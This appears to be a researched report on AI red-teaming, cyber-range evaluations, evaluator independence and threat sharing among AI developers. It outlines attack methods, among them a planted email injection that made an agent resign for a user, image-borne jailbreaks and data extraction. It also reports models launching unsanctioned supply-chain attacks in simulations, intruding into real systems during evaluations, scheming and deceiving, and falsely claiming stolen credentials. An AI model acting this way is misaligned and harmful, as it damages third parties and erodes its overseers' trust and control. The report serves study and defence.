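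Closed models do not keep their lead over open-weight models for long. Also in July, UK AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The two models performed about equally well on three simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest network.

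These results give defenders advance warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, a model with the same ability and no safeguards will probably be available to everyone within a year.

### The December 2026 cyber-range result

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack. UK AISI's ranges became too easy within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to UK AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed an attack simulation too.

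UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders left no weak path for the model to find, and they followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. An infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

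| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

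The conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it normally does when measuring capability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder during a typical 15-hour run and cut off its access. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company.

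The Zero Energy result does support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and UK AISI took the same view of its results. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is only a single simulated target, but the result is good evidence for the second ability and much weaker evidence for the first.

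A developer can respond to a capability by restricting who uses the model and strengthening its safeguards, and possible victims can improve their defences, but nobody can fix the capability itself as OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said the Critical rating required additional safeguards before GPT-6 Astra's release, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when UK AISI announced the result. The public's protection from it now depends heavily on safeguards that the institute had switched off for the range test, so the test provides no evidence about how long they would hold up against an expert.

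### A finding that the company's own tests did not suggest

Government testers also study whether models attack targets nobody asked them to attack. In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing attacked a real software project without being asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it for similar behaviour in scenarios simulated entirely by another AI, so no real system was at risk. The institute told the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and turned off the classifiers that would normally block unauthorised attacks.

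GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Tampering with shared software in this way is a supply-chain attack, which can reach everyone who installs the software. The model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unauthorised attacks for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

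By contrast, OpenAI had said that in its tests Astra was far less inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions, SecurityWeek reported that month. Both results can be true, because a model may respect one kind of limit and ignore another. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol in general, and UK AISI found an important situation in which it behaved worse.

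The 29.2% figure comes from scenarios designed to tempt the model, with the classifiers off, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. The finding is most useful to companies that run cyber evaluations, because it gives them a specific reason to isolate this model carefully.

### What the public record leaves out

Almost everything known about how companies repaired the flaws comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. Each company chose which findings to describe and had good reasons to withhold some, but its selection probably favours flaws that it fixed quickly or well.

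Press coverage adds little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies on the two companies' accounts for the findings. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers initially believed the ChatGPT Agent flaws were harmless, whereas OpenAI attributes that belief to CAISI. If CyberScoop is right, OpenAI had underestimated a serious flaw in its own product. Without a report from CAISI, outsiders have little to check either version against.

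Most developers are missing from the record. UK AISI announced closer partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes none about fixes to either company's products comparable to its September 2025 post on working with Anthropic and OpenAI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the systems in its safeguard comparisons, so readers cannot tell which recent models are vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. CAISI has withheld most of its results.

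The biggest unknown is whether fixes last. Nobody has reported whether the ChatGPT Agent fix survived later versions, or whether OpenAI's biological safeguards are as strong now as they were in August 2025. Companies replace their models every few months and adjust their filters in between, so an old weakness can return by accident.

For ordinary software, a public vulnerability entry usually gives the flaw's severity, the versions it affects and the version that repairs it, often without explaining how to carry out the attack. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. A hospital can look up the known flaws in its web browser and check that it has installed the fixes, but for now it has no comparable way to check the safeguards of the AI model its staff use.

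## Who red-teams for AI companies, and on what terms?

AI companies get red-teaming from their own staff, specialist firms and non-profits, experts recruited for particular projects, and people who enter contests or claim bounties. Terms differ a good deal within each group, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| Testers | Who pays | What they can use | How long they have | Who controls the findings |
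|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The company, through salaries | Unreleased models and internal tools | As long as the company wants | The company |
| Specialist firm or non-profit | Usually the company; some non-profits rely on donations | Whatever the agreement allows, from a test account to a desk in the company's office | Usually weeks | The agreement decides, and companies often keep a right to redact |
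| Recruited experts | The company, by the project | Early versions of a model | Weeks or months | The company, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| Contest or bounty | The company or sponsors, through prizes | A released model or a test version | From a week to a couple of months, or with no end date | The organiser's rules decide |

### In-house teams

Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. The testers start from a harm that a product could cause, such as leaking a customer's files, and work back to the ways someone might cause it. They decide whom to imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. They then give their findings to the product team, which develops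 the fix.

Under this arrangement, testers do not have to defend a product they built, but they depend on the product teams to fix the flaws they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many flaws they found or how many the product teams fixed. Their paper is therefore much better evidence about how to attack AI products than about whether such testing makes them safer.

The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepts text and images usually refused to produce illegal content when testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the instructions across an image.

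In another operation, the testers attacked a whole product. They used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover the product's internal functions, planted an instruction that made it write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed this weakness, because the damage came from what the product allowed the model to do.

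The team also looks for harms that no existing test covers. To see whether a model could run telephone scams, the testers jailbroke it, gave it some persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turns speech into text and text into speech. They produced a working demonstration of an automated scam system that needs no human caller.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have in-house teams too. These teams can start work before anyone outside the company knows a model exists, and they can see things the company would never show a customer. The company also decides what to tell the public about the results.

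### Specialist firms and non-profits

Companies go to specialists for skills they lack, or for a second opinion. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, SecureBio on biological risks, Apollo Research on deception by models, and Gray Swan on jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The company and the testers agree which version of the model the testers will get, whether its safeguards will be on, how long the work will last and what must stay confidential. The testers report to the company, which decides what to change. A summary often appears in the model's system card, where the developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

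Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 shows that an outside tester can influence a release but does not control it. According to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025, Apollo tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions, and released the model. The public learned of Apollo's warning only because Anthropic chose to include it in the system card.

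Hiring outsiders also brings risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during evaluations built by a single outside partner. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents. It has moved from testing individual models towards assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. The assessment covered a single month, and the terms let a company drop out silently.

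METR argues in its June 2026 progress report that repeating such an assessment at intervals is much more promising for this kind of risk than examining one model when it goes on sale. That seems right, because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do, and a test at public release would come too late to catch anything that happened in those months.

### Recruited experts

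Recruited networks supply AI companies with people they may need only briefly, such as a virologist for two weeks or a native speaker of Swahili for an afternoon. OpenAI issued an open call for members of its network in 2023, and pays them when they join a project.

More than 100 outside red-teamers tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, according to its system card. Between them, they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, as OpenAI trained it and added safeguards. OpenAI then used their findings to build repeatable tests.

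Turning findings into tests matters because the experts eventually leave. If a chemist finds that a model gives dangerous advice when asked in the style of an exam question, the company can write hundreds of similar questions and put them to every later version. But those questions gradually become a list of old attacks, a problem that CAISI's hijacking experiment exposed.

Experts also work under the company's confidentiality rules, so they usually cannot tell anyone else if the company ignores their findings. A chemist who reported a dangerous answer during testing and sees it again in the finished product may be allowed to report it only to the company.

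### Contests and bounties

Contests bring in people whom a company would not have thought to hire. Anthropic ran a private bounty and then a public challenge to test its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that government testers also attacked, so its experience with them is unusually well documented.

For the private bounty, Anthropic invited independent testers to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could use any technique they liked. To win, they needed a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. The bounty lasted two months and offered up to $15,000, according to VentureBeat. Some 183 people spent roughly 3,000 hours on it, and nobody won.

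The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic rebuilt it and opened the new version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them got through all eight questions with a single universal jailbreak.

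The two groups attacked different filters, and the second filter had to let more ordinary conversation through, so these results don't prove that the public is better at jailbreaking than invited testers. It is safer to conclude that a bounty nobody wins is evidence about one version of a system, and that the evidence no longer applies once the company changes the system.

The rules also determine what counts as a failure. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic rewarded only universal jailbreaks, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The rule targets attackers who need help with every step of making a weapon, but an attacker who already knows most of them may need only one or two answers.

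In May 2025 Anthropic ended one bounty and moved its participants to an invitation-only programme that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Participants in Anthropic's ongoing bounty, which HackerOne administers, still look for universal jailbreaks, but the bounty also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, organised with UK AISI and others, was much larger and focused on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic situations for cash prizes. In one example, an attacker gets a medical assistant to open and reveal another patient's records. More than 60,000 of the participants' 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

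That is a success rate of about 3%, but attackers can keep trying. When the organisers tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all broke most of the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. In a later Gray Swan contest that CAISI analysed, more than 400 participants tried to hijack agents running on 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

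Some public exercises look for harms that security specialists tend to overlook. For example, a model might produce an insulting stereotype in Thai that English-speaking engineers would miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers two public exercises. One was a 2024 pilot that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran for NIST, with an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. The other was a challenge in Singapore on cultural and linguistic bias that involved nine countries.

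Contests are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. Participants share tips and choose targets that pay. They also have permission to attack, while criminals have to worry about getting caught.

### Automated red-teaming

Microsoft's testers could no longer check every product by hand, so they built PyRIT, a free toolkit that automates much of the work. A tester gives it a harmful goal, and it can generate prompts, disguise them (for example, by translating or encoding them), send them to the target and score the replies. It can also repeat the same attack many times.

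Newer systems train one AI model to attack another. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it does this for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacking model writes a malicious instruction and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent. It then uses a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the instruction before trying again.

The system found one attack that used an email instructing the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks like this. Google DeepMind also runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models.

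Machines are better than people at running many attacks, persisting with them and repeating them after each change to a model. A company can rerun thousands overnight, which no human team could do. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking showed that automated attacks can also defeat some of the best safeguards available.

People still do better than automated tools at deciding what is worth attacking and at recognising an unfamiliar kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the human element "crucial". An automated judge may not correctly assess whether an answer about a pathogen would work, or whether a chatbot's reply would hurt someone in distress.

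Automated scores can be misleading on their own, as Anthropic's classifiers show. When the company tested the rebuilt version on 10,000 AI-written jailbreak attempts, only 4.4% got through, compared with 86% for the unprotected model. In the public challenge that followed, people beat all eight levels within a week. They used jailbreaks that Anthropic had not thought of and so had not included in the automated test. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the gap between automated and human attackers has probably narrowed.

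### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some outside evaluators check a company's reasoning instead of attacking its models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the dangers of its own models. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic gave METR the internal version, which included material left out of the public one.

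Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It argued that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if the first two claims were wrong in some cases.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this conclusion was correct. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

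This is weaker support than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. Of the reasons to think the risk is low, limited capability is the only one that disappears as models improve, and they are improving quickly.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. An outsider who read only the published version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

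METR wrote the review from the internal report alone, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained further unpublished evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. METR's reviews have led to corrections. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR later issued an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

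### More access, more redactions

Anthropic changed its terms for evaluators on 15 October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Six METR staff began working inside the company, with company equipment and permission to use internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

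On 5 November, METR published two reviews based on much greater access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

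METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether METR's own findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

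*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public about how much AI was speeding up research with what it told METR. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but only an evaluator with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

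The October review was based on a single document and published without redactions, while the November assessment used far more evidence that readers cannot examine. METR's judgement in November is probably better informed, but the public has to take more of it on trust, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Money is the most obvious threat to independence. A firm that depends on contracts from a few AI companies has a reason not to annoy them, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding. METR avoids this by relying on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and declines donations from frontier developers' employees, although the companies give it large amounts of free model use. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

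SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

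The point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot delay a model or compel Anthropic to hand over a document. METR's published work gives less support to the point about social ties, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have called its host's report "far from adequate". Friendships could still influence which questions METR asks, and outsiders could not easily tell.

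Access and independence are also of little use if evaluators lack competence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Redacting details of a test makes it harder for others to repeat.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found little agreement about what red-teaming means or what it should cover. It warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully say that outsiders red-teamed its model even if three contractors spent only an afternoon trying simple prompts. The claim is informative only if the company also says who the testers were, what they could use, how long they had and what the company changed afterwards.

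### Researchers whom nobody invited

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. A researcher who tests a model without it may break the terms of service, because prompts that reveal a weak safeguard look just like attempts to misuse the model. The company may close the researcher's account, or even sue.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research that follows established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close researchers' accounts for such work. For example, an academic who finds that a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers dangerous advice could report it without losing the account she needs to finish her study.

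Companies have real reasons for caution. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, published jailbreaks can help attackers, and details of training or safeguards may be commercially valuable. Longpre and colleagues respond that their proposal would not shield criminals, since it would protect only people who had obeyed the law and strict disclosure rules, and someone would check this afterwards. They insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed. A company that judged alone would be most likely to deny protection when a finding embarrassed it.

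Researchers protected by a safe harbour still need somewhere to send their reports. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group called for standard forms for reporting AI flaws, broadly scoped disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would matter for jailbreaks like those in the Gray Swan contest, which often worked on several companies' models.

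Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, if the jailbreaks extract information about biological threats. But its bounty was invitation-only, and OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5 required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found.

These programmes serve companies' most urgent security needs. They offer little to a researcher who wants to study whether a model gives worse medical advice to poor patients, or to one who wants to publish a flaw the developer has decided not to fix.

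## How do AI companies warn one another of threats?

Attacks that work on one company's model often work on its rivals' models too, as Gray Swan's contest showed. A company that quietly fixes a jailbreak may therefore leave its competitors exposed. Since March 2025, the largest American developers have had an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to warn one another privately.

### Why would a company help its rivals?

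Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar chatbots. Alder discovers that a certain style of prompt gets its chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and it retrains its filter. Birch's chatbot has the same weakness, but only Alder knows. Warning Birch wouldn't improve Alder's filter any further, and it could hurt Alder's business. Birch's sales staff might tell Alder's customers about the flaw, and Birch would benefit from weeks of Alder's work for free.

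Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each find one flaw a month that they could warn the other about. Sending a warning loses a company 2 points, and receiving one gains it 5. If both share, each gains 3 points a month. If neither does, they gain nothing. If Birch shares and Alder keeps quiet, Alder gains 5 and Birch loses 2. Whatever Birch does, Alder is 2 points better off keeping quiet, and the same is true for Birch. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies end up with nothing when they could have had 3 points each.

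Reciprocity helps because the companies face the same choice every month. If Birch stops sending warnings as soon as Alder does, Alder saves 2 points this month and gives up 3 in every later month. But Birch may not notice that Alder has stopped, because a company that is hiding a flaw looks just like one that has not found any.

Anonymity makes it less risky to send a warning, since a flaw can't embarrass Alder if nobody can trace it to the company. But anonymity is hard to achieve in a small group, where the details of a filter may reveal whose it is. It also makes it harder to hold members to sharing in return, because they can't see who has stopped contributing.

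A trusted intermediary can pass warnings between companies, recording who sent each one but hiding the name from everyone else. It can also remove trade secrets first. But the companies have to trust it with their worst flaws, and the extra step takes time.

The real incentives are probably less bleak than these numbers. A disaster involving Birch's chatbot might bring new regulation for Alder too, so Alder has some interest in keeping Birch safe.

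### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six of the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the voluntary agreement. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Flaws** that could compromise a frontier model, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, and information about who might be behind them.
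- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's new ability to help develop a chemical weapon or to carry out cyberattacks.

Information about capabilities is probably the most awkward kind to share, because a company that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is.

The Frontier Model Forum has published only an outline of how companies share warnings. Each company decides whether to share information, which must fit one of the three categories. The information then goes to other members through the Forum's confidential system, and the Forum tries to reach the teams that build defences against the problem. Before the agreement, the Forum tested a simpler version with material that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies.

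The Forum has not said publicly who screens a warning, whether every member receives it, how quickly it arrives or whether the sender can stay anonymous. It also hasn't mentioned any penalty for a member that receives warnings but never sends any. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the agreement solves Alder and Birch's problem.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists the only purposes for which members may use the information they receive. If Birch received Alder's jailbreak, it could train its own filter on it, turn it into a test, or prepare a plan for responding to an attack. It could also generate artificial training data from it to close a known safety gap. The list does not allow Birch to use the warning to make its chatbot better at coding or to win over Alder's customers. The Forum has not explained how it would detect a breach of these rules.

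Antitrust law is one reason for these limits. Competitors that exchange information about their plans can use it to avoid competing, which is illegal. For example, if six developers discussed an alarming new capability and all agreed to delay their next models, they might make the public safer, but a regulator might see rivals conspiring to hold back products. The Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define what members could share. It also had to protect members' intellectual property, since a detailed description of how an attack got past a filter can reveal how the filter works. The Forum says the narrow scope also has a practical purpose, because the right specialists will keep taking part only if what they receive is useful to them.

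### What has the agreement achieved?

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum was calling the first year's results "promising" and crediting the exchange with concrete security improvements at member companies.

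The Forum did not say how many warnings members had sent, which members had sent them or how long the fixes took. It also did not describe any attack that a warning had stopped.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June. His written testimony in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes the exchange as successfully established but gives no figures or cases that would fill these gaps. To show that attackers were already using frontier models, he cited published reports from Anthropic and Google. Confidentiality may explain the lack of detail, and the private channel may well carry better material. But the number of warnings would be of little use to an attacker, and it would show how often members use the channel.

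Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they tell it. He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including those between developers and the government, before creating new ones. That may be good advice, but the Forum runs one of the existing channels and could benefit if policymakers follow it.

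Several important developers are outside the agreement. Elon Musk's xAI is not a Forum member, though it has an agreement with CAISI and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a published safety framework. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are not members either, nor is France's Mistral. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Even if the Forum expands as planned, bringing in Chinese developers would be difficult because of export controls and because Forum members accuse some of them of copying American models.

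### Sharing information to stop copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone does it covertly, usually against the terms of service, by sending the stronger model huge numbers of questions.

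The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to copy a model by questioning it. Copiers may ask the model to show its reasoning on hard science problems, correct another model's reasoning, or explain in detail how it marks an answer. A physics teacher might make the same requests, so a company that sees only its own traffic may struggle to tell a copier from a legitimate customer. If one company closes a thousand suspicious accounts and tells another what they had in common, the second can look for the same pattern. The risk is that the second company repeats the first one's mistakes, and a legitimate customer loses access to both chatbots.

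The security argument against distillation is that a student model can learn a teacher model's skills without its safeguards. A model that has learned to find software flaws in this way may help anyone who asks. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that some copied models could have military uses. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action against copying. This goes too far, because a water company that repairs an old flaw is safer from every attacker, whichever model they use. Still, if copying helps explain why open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, preventing it would give defenders more time.

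The simpler, commercial argument is that a copied model competes with the original, but whoever copied it did not have to pay for most of the research. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) treats the collaboration as a response to industrial espionage.

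The arrangement seems to be commercial protection with a real security benefit. According to Bloomberg, the companies are looking for copying that breaks their terms of service. A rival that copied only a model's ability to write advertisements would break those terms without making anyone less safe. The security case is much stronger for skills such as hacking or designing pathogens. Copying through ordinary paid accounts also fits only loosely under the agreement, which covers "unauthorized access or manipulation". In June, Meserole said legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, so the companies may be unsure of their legal position.

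### Public threat reports

Companies can also warn everyone at once by publishing reports. OpenAI has done so since 2024, when it described a covert Iranian influence operation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals with little skill were using AI to develop and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. That November Google described malware that, while running, used an AI model to write malicious functions.

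Anyone can read these public reports, including xAI, Moonshot and hospital security teams. Attackers can read them too, so companies leave things out. Publishing also changes Alder's incentives, because reporting a criminal it caught makes it look vigilant and reporting a filter that failed makes it look careless. Public reports therefore probably contain far more about caught criminals than about failed filters.

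The best-known example is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic had detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and believed the group was working for the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a small number of them. The group told Claude that it was a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

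Other AI developers could use this to search their own records for customers who claimed to be security testers and sent a stream of small technical tasks faster than any person could. Security teams elsewhere learned that one group could now attack many targets at once with very few people.

Critics complained that the report included nothing that security teams could search for. Such reports usually list indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of their files. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic gave none, and thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify.

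The criticism is fair, although the known victims needed the indicators less because Anthropic had notified them directly. An organisation that the same group might have attacked with another company's model had no way to check without the indicators. The Forum's agreement covers indicators of this kind, so members could have exchanged them privately, but the Forum has not said whether they did.

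### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

In October 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, launched a scheme that lets anyone report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a website (MITRE, 2024). MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of a trusted group, whose members receive anonymised reports from everyone else. This gives a bank that wants to know how criminals attack other banks' chatbots a reason to report an attack on its own.

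In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Christina Liaghati, who leads MITRE's AI security work, said that removing identifying details lets organisations share without worrying about their reputations. MITRE also made few questions compulsory so that people would finish the form. It records the answers in a standard threat-intelligence format that security software can read.

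MITRE publishes some cases in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving Ray, a program for running AI work across many computers. Ray's default settings let outsiders submit jobs without permission, and security scans missed this because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Attackers exploited these settings for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, and the estimated cost of the hijacked computing was almost $1 billion.

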